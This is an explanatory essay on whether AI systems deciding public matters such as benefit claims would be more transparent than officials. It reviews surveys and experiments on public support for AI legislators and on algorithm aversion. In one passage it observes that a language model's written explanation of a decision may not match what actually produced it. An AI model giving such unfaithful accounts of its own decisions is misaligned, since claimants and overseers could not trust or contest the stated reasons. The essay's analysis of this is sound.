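# Do people expect AI decision-makers to be more transparent than officials, and would they be?

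## What it would mean for a machine to decide more transparently than an official

Governments decide who gets a disability benefit, who wins a contract and who leaves prison early. For most of history, these decisions have been made by officials, meaning people with public authority such as civil servants, judges and ministers. Artificial intelligence (AI) is now taking on parts of that work. According to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026), some US states are introducing AI chatbots to answer questions about eligibility for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Florida lawmakers included an AI system that checks eligibility for food aid in the state's 2027 budget.

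Some people would let AI replace officials, or even legislators. One argument is that a machine would be more transparent, because an official can hide a motive, whereas a machine follows a procedure that somebody could in principle inspect. Albania's government has promised that AI will make its public tenders transparent. Whether the argument works depends heavily on what "transparent" means, and the word can mean several things even when applied to a single refused benefit claim.

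### A refused claim

Personal Independence Payment is a British benefit that helps with the extra costs of living with a disability. *The Social Security (Personal Independence Payment) Regulations 2013* set out a points test for it. One part of the test covers daily living activities, such as preparing food and taking nutrition, and a separate part covers mobility. For each activity, the regulations list descriptors, which are short statements of what a person can manage, each worth a number of points. Someone who needs an aid or appliance to cook a simple meal gets 2 points, someone who needs supervision or assistance gets 4, and someone who cannot prepare and cook food at all gets 8. A total of 8 points across the daily living activities counts as limited ability and leads to the standard rate, while 12 counts as severely limited ability and leads to a higher rate.

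A claimant might need prompting to eat, which is worth 4 points, and also have trouble cooking. If the decision-maker records the cooking trouble as needing an aid, worth 2 points, the total is 6 and the claim fails. Choosing "supervision or assistance" instead would raise the total to 8, and the claimant would qualify.

The regulations do give instructions for picking. Normally the descriptor has to fit on more than half the days in a window that runs from three months back to nine months ahead, and where two descriptors fit, the one with more points applies. A person counts as able to do something only if they can do it safely, to an acceptable standard, as often as they reasonably need to, and in no more than twice the longest time that someone without the condition would normally take. So the sum is trivial, and the hard part is finding out what goes on in the claimant's kitchen. (The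 test may not last. According to the Department for Work and Pensions' *Timms Review of Personal Independence Payment* (2026), a government-commissioned review has called for a new assessment, and ministers plan a White Paper in the new year.)

In the real system, a person chooses the descriptors and the points table only determines the score. Separating these two roles makes it easier to compare how different decision-makers could reach the same refusal. A caseworker might read the file, talk to the claimant and decide based on an overall view of the case. Software might apply the points table to the boxes the claimant ticked on a form. A language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce text, might receive the regulations and the file and write the decision letter.

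### What the claimant could ask for

The claimant could want access, meaning that the rules, code, data or records are open to inspection. The points table does very well here, since the regulations are public and anybody can redo the sum. With the caseworker, the claimant might see the guidance, the file and any notes, but not the caseworker's thinking. The language model's operator could in principle disclose every stored number and every calculation that led to the letter, which is far more than anyone will get from a caseworker. But the philosopher Buijsman points out that deep neural networks, which include language models, perform too many operations to survey and that any single one is hard to interpret, so the claimant could have complete access and still not understand the decision.

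Most claimants would probably prefer an explanation of the decision in terms they can follow. "You scored 6 and needed 8, because we found that you can cook with an aid" would be enough. A caseworker or a language model can write that sentence, and ordinary software can print it from a template.

The sentence could be wrong about what happened. Suppose the caseworker noticed that the claimant was well dressed and cheerful, and decided to refuse the claim before getting to the question about cooking. The letter about cooking aids would still be clear and polite, but it would not be a faithful explanation, which has to name the factors that actually produced the decision. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that giving reasons for a decision does not in itself reveal the process behind it. On their account, much official judgment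 rests on hunches and impressions below the level of conscious belief, and people are often mistaken about their own motives and invent reasons afterwards. A dishonest caseworker and an honest one with poor self-knowledge could send the same letter. So could a language model, which generates its explanation as it does any other text, and that explanation may or may not match what produced the decision.

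The points table avoids this problem, at least for the step from inputs to decision. The claim failed because 6 is less than 8, and the printout shows that. But if a person chose the input "needs an aid", the claimant will want to know why, and the table doesn't explain that choice.

A decision-maker can also offer a justification, meaning reasons that would support the decision, whether or not they produced it. A second caseworker could justify a refusal by finding good grounds in the file that the first never considered. For some purposes that is enough, and Zerilli and colleagues think it is roughly what people get from officials anyway. They would have AI systems justify decisions in the same everyday terms of beliefs and aims, and they doubt that seeing how the system works internally would serve most people better. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022) gives the example of a selection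 committee, whose choice people explain by what the members believed about the candidates and their aim of finding the right one. It also points out that many philosophers deny that current algorithms have beliefs or aims. If they are right, a machine may have none to report.

Accepting a justification in place of the real cause of a decision makes the decision harder to appeal. Zerilli and colleagues themselves observe that nobody can appeal a decision without knowing its basis. A claimant who has only a justification can challenge it on its merits, but if the real cause of the refusal was the claimant's accent, the justification will not reveal that. Even if the claimant defeats the justification, the office can write another.

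### What people call an algorithm

In the broad sense relevant to public decisions, an algorithm is any fixed or learned procedure that turns case data into a decision or a score, so the term covers some very different methods.

A points table is a rule that people wrote down in advance. Somebody decided that needing supervision to cook is worth 4 points, and because the table is public, anyone who thinks that number is wrong can argue against it.

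A trained statistical model gets its rule from old cases. Its developers collect past claims and their outcomes. A program then adjusts a set of weights on the information in the files until the resulting scores match the old outcomes as closely as possible, and those weights are used to score new claims. If refusals tended to follow earlier refusals in the old files, the model can learn to count an earlier refusal against a claimant without anyone deciding that it should. A patient reader can take in a model with a dozen weights on one page, but a large neural network can have billions, arranged in layers, and a single weight rarely stands for anything a claimant would recognise.

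This is why access to an algorithm almost fully explains its decisions in some cases but not in others. Zerilli and colleagues write that the design of a system with hand-set rules already covers whatever the system can do, whereas a deep learning system learns its own method, and not even its developer knows beforehand how it will treat an unforeseen case. They allow that simple rules can also produce baffling results once there are enough of them. *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation* (2023) calls "algorithmic transparency" a flawed notion for machine learning, though not for explicitly programmed systems, and proposes asking instead how far someone can explain a model's behaviour in human terms.

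A language model is also a neural network, but it has learned to predict text, and its developers have then trained it further to follow instructions. It doesn't need a set of old claims to learn from to decide a benefit claim, because it can work from the regulations and the file it receives. Gizmodo reported in 2024 that Nevada planned an AI system for unemployment appeals that would use an existing Google model to look up material in a database of unemployment law and previous appeals. People can read part of such a model's input, and its output can include reasons in ordinary prose, unlike a bare score. Researchers are still working out how to interpret the computation between the input and the output.

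For the refused claim, the possibilities look roughly like this:

| Decision-maker | Access | Explanation | Faithful explanation | Justification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Caseworker | Rules, file and notes, but not the caseworker's thinking | Yes, if the caseworker writes one | Uncertain | Yes |
| Points table | Complete | Yes, the points and the threshold | Yes for the sum, no for the choice of descriptors | Only through the reasons people had for the rules |
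| Trained statistical model | Complete in principle, readable only if the model is small | A score, perhaps with the main factors | Good for a small model, approximate for a large one | Someone else has to supply it |
| Language model | Complete in principle, far too much to read | Yes, in fluent prose | Uncertain | Yes |

Survey questions seldom make these distinctions. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes and categorised 99 of them as concerning AI in general. Someone who hears "an algorithm will decide your claim" may picture the points table, and someone who hears "AI" may picture a chatbot. Their answers could differ even if they held the same views about both systems. Surveys also vary in what they measure. Biały and colleagues note that researchers often use "acceptance", "trust" and "attitude" interchangeably,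 though a person might accept a system without trusting it much.

### Incorruptible, impartial, consistent

People also call a decision-maker transparent when they mean that it is incorruptible, impartial or consistent. An incorruptible decision-maker does not change the outcome for a bribe or a favour. An impartial one ignores who the claimant is, except where the rules make that relevant. A consistent one treats like cases alike. A decision-maker whose workings nobody could inspect might have all three properties. A caseworker who wrote "refused because I dislike this man" in a public file would be transparent about the decision without being impartial.

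Personal Independence Payment shows that a decision process can have one of these properties without the others. Its criteria are public, but people who answered a call for evidence from the Timms Review said that assessors interpret them differently, so similar cases get different results. (These people chose to respond, so their answers don't show how common the problem is.) Replacing the assessors with software that scored the form directly would remove the inconsistency between assessors, but it would not make the test fair. Respondents also complained that the descriptors fit mental illness and fluctuating conditions badly, and software would apply a bad descriptor to everyone.

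The confusion is understandable, because one reason to want transparency is to check for the other things, as when an auditor searches records for bribes. A machine with no private interests has no reason to hide anything, but it can still work in a way that nobody can follow, and the people who choose its rules, training data or inputs may have motives of their own.

*Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, by Hill, disputes the view that AI need not be more transparent than people are. Hill doesn't contest the claim that AI is already about as transparent as a human decision-maker, but argues that the same degree of opacity is more worrying in a machine. In Hill's view, the hidden workings of human minds are fairly stable, similar from person to person and comparatively safe, while AI systems vary widely and change fast. That seems right as a general caution. Within a single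 benefits office, though, one model reading every file could be more uniform than hundreds of caseworkers. Even then, the model might answer the same file differently on two occasions, and a mistake built into it could affect every claimant at once.

### Who actually decides

An AI can decide a case alone, which is full delegation, or it can inform, draft or recommend while a person decides, which is assistance. Nevada describes its appeals system as assistance. "We have to have human review with everything that we do," the director of the responsible department told The Nevada Independent. Assistance complicates matters for the claimant, because a faithful explanation would have to cover both what produced the model's recommendation and whether the official did more than sign it.

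Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, treat the use of AI in public administration as delegation and ask whether people can understand the decisions (assessability), whether the government could take the task back (dependency), and whether people can challenge the outcome (contestability). Only assessability is a matter of transparency, so a claimant may understand a refusal perfectly and still have nobody to appeal to.

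In research on attitudes to machine judgment, algorithm aversion is a preference for a human's judgment over an algorithm's, even when the algorithm does as well or better. Algorithm appreciation is the tendency to give the same advice more weight when it is labelled as coming from an algorithm. Neither term refers to transparency, and a person could favour an algorithm simply because it is quick.

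### Three claims to keep apart

The idea that AI would win support by deciding more openly than officials bundles together three claims, which need different evidence.

The first claim is that people expect AI to be more transparent than officials. Testing it requires asking people, preferably about a particular kind of system and a particular sense of "transparent." People can be enthusiastic about AI in general, or believe that machines cannot take bribes, without expecting AI to be more transparent.

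The second claim is that this expectation drives support for AI. A person might expect AI to be more transparent but support it for another reason, such as its speed or their disgust with politicians. The best test is a survey experiment that randomly assigns some respondents to read that an AI system will explain its decisions and others to read that it will not. A difference in support between the groups would show that transparency matters to them. It would take more work to show that people outside the experiment support AI because they expect it to be transparent.

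The third claim is that the expectation is correct, which opinion polls can't test. Whether it is correct depends on the systems, the officials and what governments choose to release. The answer may also depend on what transparency means. A language model could easily write a clearer letter than an overworked caseworker without giving a more faithful account of the decision. The comparison also has to hold both to the same standard. It would be unfair to the official to compare their private thoughts with the machine's published code, or to the machine to compare its billions of weights with the official's stated reasons.

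## Polls on handing legislators' seats or decisions to AI

Different polls have found support for handing political decisions to AI among half of respondents, a quarter, and less than one in twenty. Some of this variation comes from who took part, but most of it seems to come from what the pollsters asked and what people had to compare the AI with. *What does the public think about AI*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that survey results on AI depend heavily on framing, sampling and timing. The polls also didn't ask about transparency, so they measure support for AI but can't show whether people support it because they expect it to be more open.

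### The European polls

IE University in Spain has surveyed Europeans about technology since 2019. That January, it questioned 2,500 adults in France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and the UK. According to the World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians*, a quarter of them preferred AI to politicians. In one sentence of the article, AI makes policy decisions instead of politicians, but in another it guides decisions about how the country is governed. The first is full delegation and the second could be only assistance, so it is unclear which one these respondents wanted.

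Two years later the figure had apparently doubled. IE University's *European Tech Insights 2021* surveyed 2,769 adults in 11 countries: Estonia, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Spain, Sweden, the UK, China and the United States. It asked how they felt about having fewer members of the national parliament and letting an AI algorithm take the freed seats. The algorithm would use the respondent's data to "maximise your interests". Among Europeans, 51% were in favour. Support reached 66% in Spain and 59% in Italy, while 69% of British respondents were against. In China 75% were in favour, and 60% of Americans were opposed.

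People could say yes to that question without wanting AI to govern. König (2023) points out in *Citizen conceptions of democracy and support for artificial intelligence in government* that some may simply have wanted a smaller parliament. The question also includes a promise that the algorithm will work, and work for the respondent personally. No real legislature could keep that promise to everyone, because people's interests conflict. Humans would also keep the other seats, and could presumably outvote the algorithm.

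Only 51% of Europeans were in favour, 16% strongly and 35% somewhat. IE University shows no "I don't know" answers for this question, although it does for several others in the same survey, so people without a view probably had to pick a side. The respondents came from online panels and were representative by age and sex. If they were split evenly between countries, there were only about 250 in each, and chance alone could move a country's figure by six points either way. The 51% matches the plain average of the nine European results, which gives Estonia as much weight as Germany. Weighting the countries by population would bring it down to about 50%.

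The survey question was about giving some parliamentary seats to an algorithm, but IE University titled its press release *1 in 2 Europeans want to replace national MPs with robots*, which suggests replacing the whole parliament with robots.

In the same 2021 survey, IE University told people that AI can make data-driven decisions "with accuracy often surpassing humans" and asked whether they would rather have a human or an AI make various decisions about them. Even then, only 30% of Europeans chose the AI to approve their social welfare payments, and about a third chose it for a work visa. Taken at face value, the survey has the strange implication that Europeans were more willing to give an algorithm seats in parliament than to let one approve their welfare payments.

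In later years the university asked different questions and got much less enthusiasm. For IE University's *European Tech Insights 2024* (2024), which covered ten European countries, it described an app that uses people's political opinions to suggest candidates, and asked whether they would trust it to vote for them. About 21% said yes, including 35% of those aged 18 to 24 and 9% of those over 65. The 2024 survey also offered a middle option for public decisions, between full automation and no AI:

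| Decision | AI, fully automatic | AI with some human supervision | Against |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Matching job seekers to openings | 24.5% | 54.4% | 21.1% |
| Optimising city traffic | 22.8% | 54.6% | 22.6% |
| Processing tax returns | 16.2% | 48.7% | 35.1% |
| Eligibility for and amount of welfare | 12.4% | 46.2% | 41.4% |
| Eligibility for an immigration visa | 9.8% | 39.6% | 50.6% |
| Eligibility for parole | 7.9% | 28.1% | 64.0% |

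The welfare row can support a majority on either side. IE University adds the first two columns and reports that 58.6% of Europeans trust AI to decide on welfare. Adding the last two gives 87.6% who want a person involved. Only 12.4% favoured letting AI decide welfare claims without a person.

The same survey found that 61% of citizens didn't know their government used AI to deliver public services, and that 86.5% wanted governments to get citizens' approval before using it for the tasks in the table.

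IE University's *European Tech Insights 2025* (2025), a survey of 3,010 adults in ten countries, has no question about parliament, but 90.3% of respondents preferred a human boss who sometimes makes mistakes to a flawless AI boss. This preference may not extend to legislators, since people may value things in a boss besides correct decisions. Much like the 2021 question, this one assumed the AI would perform perfectly, yet few respondents chose it. One difference is that the 2025 question named a human alternative.

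### Better at deciding, but seldom wanted as the decider

The Collective Intelligence Project, which gathers public views on AI and passes them to developers and governments, runs online consultations called Global Dialogues. Each round has about 1,000 participants from around 70 countries, who answer set questions and vote on statements written by other participants. Zarinah Agnew, the project's research director, reported from earlier rounds that 37% of people thought AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives. In round nine, which had 1,103 participants, 36.6% agreed with much the same statement about elected representatives.

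Round nine also included a question about how people would most like their community to make decisions, and only 3.7% wanted an AI to decide on their behalf. Even if all of them also thought AI could make better decisions than their representatives, about nine in ten of the people who held that view did not choose AI to decide.

The two results are compatible because the first question is about competence, and people can think somebody would decide well without wanting to hand over the decision. The first question also compares AI only with elected representatives, whereas the second let people keep the decision for themselves, and 49.7% chose to do that with an AI helping them understand the issues. Only 8.4% wanted another person to decide for them, and 3.7% wanted the AI to. So of those willing to let somebody or something else decide, roughly three in ten picked the AI, which is not far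 below the 36.6% who thought it could do better than their representatives. This group is only about 40 people, though, so the resemblance may be luck. On this reading, the 3.7% is mostly evidence that people dislike giving up decisions, and only weak evidence about AI.

That can't be the whole explanation, because people also objected to AI making decisions they would never make themselves. Asked to assume that AI decides more accurately than humans, 70.6% said it should never set a criminal sentence. A judge would otherwise set the sentence, so a wish to keep the decision for oneself explains little of this objection. Doubt about the AI's accuracy also explains little of it, provided that people accepted the premise. A smaller majority, 65.8%, said AI should never decide the rules everyone lives under.

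One of the explanations participants endorsed most widely was that humans should decide because humans are the ones affected. At least 45% of every demographic group agreed. Taken literally, this reason would also count against judges, who don't serve the sentences they impose, though they do live under the same laws. Transparency would not answer this objection, because an AI whose every step the public could follow would still be unaffected by its decisions.

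The wording mattered even within round nine. 33% preferred an AI that quickly reaches an answer by applying existing rules over a longer in-person meeting. The Collective Intelligence Project counts this as support for assistance, but an AI that reaches the answer seems to be making the decision. Support may have been nine times as high as for "an AI deciding on their behalf" because people had already made the rules, or because the alternative was a long meeting.

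Participants were much more comfortable with AI as a helper. For decisions about spending local taxes or resources, 47.8% chose AI assistance and 28% chose human assistance. More also chose AI assistance than human assistance for local services, everyday administration and online content rules. About 77% said they would be more likely to take part if an AI gave them a personal report on what a community decision would mean for their household. 30.6% were comfortable having AI generate their arguments and 26.6% having it represent those arguments, but only 9.5% would let it attend a meeting in their place.

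#### Trust in chatbots, companies and representatives

Agnew also reports that 56.6% of people trusted AI chatbots and 15.5% distrusted them, while 34.6% trusted AI companies and 36.9% distrusted them. Faith and community leaders were trusted by 44.2%. The questions differed slightly, since people rated chatbots on whether they act in the user's best interests and companies on whether they do what is right. The gap between chatbots and companies is still large, and it makes the figures difficult to apply to government. A legislature's AI would have to come from some company or ministry, and people might judge it by its maker more than they do the chatbot on their phone.

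The Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI*, which draws on four survey rounds from 2025 with about 4,000 participants in all, goes further and says that people trust chatbots more than their elected representatives. Under that heading, however, it cites the question about who could make better decisions, not one about trust. It also says that "the global public" consistently believes AI could decide better, although by Agnew's count just over a third of participants agreed.

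The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* (2025), a review of the project's year, reports a much higher figure, with 58% of people agreeing that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than local elected representatives. That figure is probably a mistake. Agnew's 37% is consistent with the 36.6% from round nine, and the project's snapshot describes agreement as rising only slightly from one round to the next, so a jump to 58% and back is unlikely. Agnew's post does contain a 58.3%, but it comes from a question about machine consciousness and is the share who would find it convincing if an AI asked spontaneous, curious questions. Somebody may have attached that number to the wrong question. The 58% could also come from a separate question about local politicians, and nothing in the published posts rules that out. Without a check against the raw responses, 37% is the safer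 figure.

None of these percentages describes the world's population. The Collective Intelligence Project warns that Global Dialogues is not a nationally representative poll. It recruits through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and 67% of the participants in round nine were under 35. They were also more urban and more active online than people in general. Younger people were more favourable to AI in IE University's polls, so the 36.6% probably overstates support in the general population. The 3.7% is more striking, because even a young and online group hardly ever chose an AI decider.

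### Britain, Japan and Germany

National surveys with plainer questions have found much less support than IE University did. For *Democracy by algorithm* (2025), Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara asked people in the UK and Japan in November 2024 how much they supported using AI to help members of parliament decide better, and how much they supported "AI or robots taking decisions for politicians". The scale ran from 1 ("do not support at all") to 5 ("support completely").

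In the UK, the average score was 2.12 for assistance and 1.40 for replacement. Almost half of British respondents gave assistance the lowest possible score, and nearly four in five gave replacement the lowest score. Given that share and the 1.40 average, at most about one in ten could have been on the supportive side of the scale for replacement. IE University had found 31% of British respondents in favour of algorithms in parliamentary seats. The Japanese averages were higher and closer together, at 2.48 for assistance and 2.21 for replacement, but still below the midpoint of 3.

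These samples are better than most in this field. The British respondents came from YouGov's panel and the Japanese from Rakuten Insight's, and both samples were nationally representative by gender, age and political orientation. But Pickering and colleagues excluded anyone who answered "don't know" or skipped a question they needed, which cut the British sample from 1,322 to 990 and the Japanese one from 2,611 to 2,117. This removed a quarter of the British sample, and the people excluded may well have been less certain than those who remained. The phrase "AI or robots" may also have put some people off by making them picture a machine sitting in the House of Commons.

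In Germany, König surveyed 1,115 people from an online panel representative of the population aged 18 to 74 and asked about six uses of AI. In order of increasing authority, these were routine administrative tasks, complex administrative tasks, preparing political decisions, assisting members of parliament, taking decisions in place of politicians, and standing for election. Average support fell as the authority rose, and only routine administration scored above the midpoint. About 10% of people scored at or above the midpoint for the last two uses. IE University had found 46% of its German respondents in favour.

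König's respondents were not very receptive to AI when asked about politicians, even though they had first read a short description of AI with examples of it assisting or replacing professionals outside politics. In *Support for AI in Public Administration*, Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2026) again studied the UK and Japan and likewise found people relatively open to AI in routine administrative work.

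This makes IE University's 2021 result look more like a product of its wording. In the German survey, support was lowest where AI would take over from politicians, whereas IE University found more support for an algorithm in parliament than for one approving welfare payments. Most likely, many of IE University's respondents wanted fewer politicians, or something that would maximise their interests, and far fewer wanted a machine to legislate. The different years and panels could also explain the gap. Changing technology is a poor explanation for the gap in Germany, because König published the study in November 2022 and neither group of respondents had used ChatGPT.

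### Is it discontent with politicians?

The people behind the European polls attributed the support they found to disillusionment. Diego Rubio, then executive director of the IE University centre that ran the 2019 poll, said the preference for AI "probably relates to the growing mistrust" of governments and politicians. Oscar Jonsson, one of the main researchers on the 2021 report, told CNBC that year that belief in democracy had been declining for decades and that few people know their member of parliament or what that member is doing. If disillusionment does explain the support, that would fit the transparency argument, because people who can't see what their representatives are doing might hope to see more from a machine. But this is the researchers' own explanation, and the parliament question didn't record people's reasons for how they felt about the proposal.

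König tested the idea using the German survey and judged the evidence for it weak. The survey measured trust in institutions, satisfaction with how democracy works, and political disaffection (a sense that politicians represent citizens badly). In the main analysis, only satisfaction with democracy had a statistically significant link to support for replacing politicians with AI. More satisfied people were less supportive, as the theory predicts. General optimism about AI was by far the best predictor of support for using it in administration or to assist politicians.

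What people wanted from democracy mattered more, though only for the most far-reaching uses. König distinguished five views of how politics should work:

- The liberal-democratic view values a plurality of opinions and the continuing chance to contest decisions.
- The populist view holds that politics should carry out the one true will of the people.
- On the technocratic view, experts should find the best solutions.
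- On the post-democratic view, voters should leave professional politicians to get on with the job.
- The majoritarian-relativist view treats all opinions as equally valid and wants government to deliver whatever most people currently prefer.

Support for replacing politicians was lower among people who leaned towards the liberal-democratic or populist view, and higher among those who leaned towards the post-democratic or majoritarian-relativist view. Surprisingly, technocratic leanings made no clear difference. König suggests that people who want experts in charge are thinking of human experts. All these factors together explained only 16% of the variation in support for replacing politicians, and the link with the liberal-democratic view was no longer statistically significant when König combined all six uses into one scale.

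König found that people who value contesting decisions were among the least willing to let AI replace politicians. These people have an obvious use for transparency, so if they had seen AI as the more open decision-maker, they might have been drawn to it, or at least been no more hostile to it than anyone else. The result hints that they did not see AI as more open, but König did not ask how transparent they thought it would be.

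Pickering and colleagues found that Japanese respondents who trusted government more were more supportive both of AI that assists legislators and of AI that replaces them. In the UK, trust went with support for assistance but had no clear relationship with support for replacement. Distrust of government therefore did not go with greater support for AI in either country. A possible reason is that people expect the government to choose and run the AI, so those who distrust ministers have no reason to trust the AI either. British graduates were more favourable than others to AI that assists members of parliament and less favourable to AI that replaces them, which suggests that some people distinguish quite firmly between the two.

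The relationship between political ideology and support for AI also varies by country. In the UK, people further to the right were somewhat more supportive of both uses, while in Japan ideology made no statistically significant difference. Israel showed the opposite pattern to the UK. *Political ideology shapes support for the use of AI in policy-making* (Gur, Hameiri and Maaravi, 2024) reports a survey of 703 Jewish Israelis, representative by gender, age and place of residence, conducted between 3 and 5 April 2023. It compares the right with a combined centre and left group because there were too few left-wing respondents to analyse separately. The centre-left group was more supportive of using AI in government decisions and felt better about the prospect.

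Gur and colleagues had predicted this partly because personality research finds people on the left more open to new things. Israel's most right-wing government to date had also recently announced plans to weaken the judiciary, and large protests were under way. They reasoned that people on the left might want to limit that government's power, even through something as unfamiliar as AI. The survey can't separate the two explanations, since it covers one country in one week of a crisis. It also doesn't show that the Israeli left wanted AI to replace ministers, because it mostly asked about AI as a tool in governing, such as whether respondents would support using it "as often as possible" in government decisions.

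People may become more favourable to AI when their opponents are in office. That would fit Israel in 2023 and the UK in November 2024, when Labour had been in power for four months and the right was more favourable to AI. It would fit less well with the British finding on trust, and two countries are too few to support a conclusion. Asking the same people the same question before and after a change of government would be a much better test.

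## When people accept or reject algorithms in place of officials

The polls asked people to imagine a machine doing a job that no machine has ever done. Psychologists have instead watched people choose between human and algorithmic judgment, often with a little money at stake. In some of these experiments, people abandon an algorithm that predicts better than they do. In others, people follow identical advice more closely when they think it came from an algorithm. These two well-known results seem to contradict each other, but most of the contradiction is explained by what the participants had seen beforehand and which human they were comparing the algorithm with. Those details also help explain attitudes to algorithms that replace officials.

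### Abandoning an algorithm after seeing it err

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked 361 people in a university laboratory to act as admissions officers. They read real applicants' test scores, essay ratings, work experience and other details, then predicted how each applicant had ranked in the class on a measure that combined grades, classmates' respect and career success. A statistical model built from past students' records also predicted each applicant's rank.

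The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. One group practised on 15 applicants and found out how far off their own predictions were. Another saw how far off the model's predictions were, a third saw both, and a fourth skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would count in ten paid rounds. Each prediction within five percentile points of the truth earned a dollar.

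Among the people who saw both sets of predictions, the model was off by 23 percentile points on average and the participants by 27. But people who had seen how the model performed were less likely to choose it than people who had not. They were also less confident in it, averaging 2.49 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.04 among those who did no practice. Seeing their own larger mistakes did not significantly reduce people's willingness to rely on themselves.

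The pattern held when participants ranked US states by number of departing airline passengers, even though the model's average error on that task was only about half of theirs. It also held when people chose between the model's predictions and another participant's, so pride in one's own judgment can't fully explain it. Across all the experiments, 83% of those who saw both sets of practice predictions saw the model do better. In three of the four experiments that compared groups, even these people were significantly less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it perform.

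High expectations may be part of the reason. Online participants who had seen no predictions thought the model would place about 30 of the 50 states in exactly the right position, but it managed 6. Those who had seen its predictions expected about 15. Participants also overestimated themselves, expecting about 17 exact answers when people managed about 2. Even so, they always thought the model more likely than a human to make a perfect prediction, so their rejection of it did not come from believing a human had a better chance.

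This is a fairly specific kind of algorithm aversion, in which confidence starts high and drops quickly. Even after the drop, a majority sometimes still chose the algorithm. In the larger airline experiment, among participants who thought the model was more likely than they were to be perfect, 63% of those who had not seen it perform bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had.

Governments may struggle to win acceptance for algorithms because people tend to hear about them when they go wrong. Pickering and colleagues cite the algorithm used to grade British school exams in 2020, which the authorities withdrew after an outcry over fairness as well as accuracy. Transparency could make the problem worse. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that people might feel more comfortable with an algorithm they can see into, but might also be less willing to use it if transparency makes it obvious that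 it will err. Officials avoid this reaction when their mistakes stay out of public view.

### Giving more weight to an algorithm's advice

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, measured something different. Their participants made an estimate, received advice, and then had a chance to revise the estimate. The measure, called weight on advice, is the share of the distance towards the advice that a person moves:

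weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose somebody looks at a photograph and guesses that the person in it weighs 143 pounds. The advice is 163 pounds, which is 20 pounds away. If the final estimate is 152, the person has moved 9 of those 20 pounds, for a weight on advice of 9/20, or 0.45. A final estimate of 149 would give 6/20, or 0.30. Ignoring the advice gives 0 and adopting it completely gives 1. (The researchers counted anything below 0 as 0 and anything above 1 as 1. The formula doesn't work for somebody whose first estimate already equals the advice, since the bottom of the fraction is then zero.)

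In the experiment with the photograph, 202 people all received the same advice of 163 pounds. The true weight was 164. Some read that the number was the average estimate of past participants, and others that an algorithm had calculated it from past participants' estimates. Both descriptions were true, because the "algorithm" simply took an average. The average weight on advice was 0.45 with the algorithm label and 0.30 with the human one. The researchers repeated the comparison with less numerical subjects:

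| What people estimated | Participants | Weight on advice, "algorithm" label | Weight on advice, "people" label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A person's weight from a photograph | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Next positions of songs in the charts | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| How much someone would like a possible date | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

Experts did not predict this result. Logg and colleagues described the dating experiment to 119 researchers, mostly recruited through a mailing list for the study of judgment and decision-making. On average, the researchers predicted that people would give the human advice more weight.

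Appreciation in this sense is relative, so people can show it while still trusting an algorithm too little. In another experiment, some participants received advice from one randomly chosen person, and others from an algorithm that averaged the estimates of 314 people. Participants gave the algorithm's advice a weight of 0.34 and the single person's advice 0.24. An average of 314 estimates is so much more reliable than one estimate that participants would have done best to adopt it outright, giving it a weight of 1.

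Participants' idea of an algorithm also matters. When Logg and colleagues asked 226 people to define one, 42% described mathematics, an equation or a calculation, and another 26% described a step-by-step procedure. These definitions fit the points table for a disability benefit better than a language model that reads a claimant's file and writes a letter, so we can't safely assume the results would hold for language models.

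### Why experiments find both

The two groups of researchers agree about people who have not yet seen the algorithm make a mistake. Logg and colleagues point out that Dietvorst's participants either preferred the model or were indifferent before they saw it perform. The aversion in those experiments came from feedback on the model's performance. When Logg and colleagues used Dietvorst's airline task without feedback, 88% of participants chose the model's estimate over another participant's, and 66% chose it over their own.

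The gap between 88% and 66% suggests another cause. People tend to overrate their own judgment, so experiments that compare an algorithm with the participant's own judgment will show less support for algorithms than experiments that compare it with a stranger's. The stranger is the better comparison for public decisions, since claimants don't decide their own claims. But officials have training, experience and legal authority, while Logg's human advisers were mostly other participants. Preferring a formula to the guess of a random person online is little evidence that people would prefer it to a judge.

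Officials might also behave differently from claimants. Logg and colleagues gave the same forecasting questions to 70 US national security professionals and 301 members of the public. The public gave more weight to advice labelled as an algorithm's, while the professionals heavily discounted advice from either source. With the algorithm's advice, the professionals' forecasts were less accurate than the public's. So an official may ignore a model's recommendation even when the public would want them to follow it. Pickering and colleagues mention the opposite danger, that officials defer to algorithms without checking them.

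The type of task matters too. Castelo, Bos and Lehmann report in *Let the Machine Decide* that consumers often expect algorithms to do worse on tasks that seem subjective, even though this is becoming less true. Deciding whether a claimant can cook "to an acceptable standard" requires somebody to judge what is acceptable, whereas a forecast of airline traffic can eventually be checked against the actual figure. Dietvorst's participants made a similar distinction. They rated the model better at weighing information consistently, but thought people were better at learning from mistakes and, when it came to students, at treating each one individually. A benefits office needs both consistency and individual treatment, so people could favour either decision-maker depending on which they had in mind.

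*Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) separates two motives for aversion to algorithms. People may believe that algorithms are less able than humans, or they may prefer humans even when both are equally able. In Antoniou's experiment, people judged whether answers to economic questions were correct after reading that either human economists or AI chatbots had written them. Participants did not systematically favour the economists. This could mean that they had neither motive, at least for marking an answer right or wrong. But no participant was subject to a chatbot's decision, so the experiment was unlikely to reveal a dislike of being decided about by a machine.

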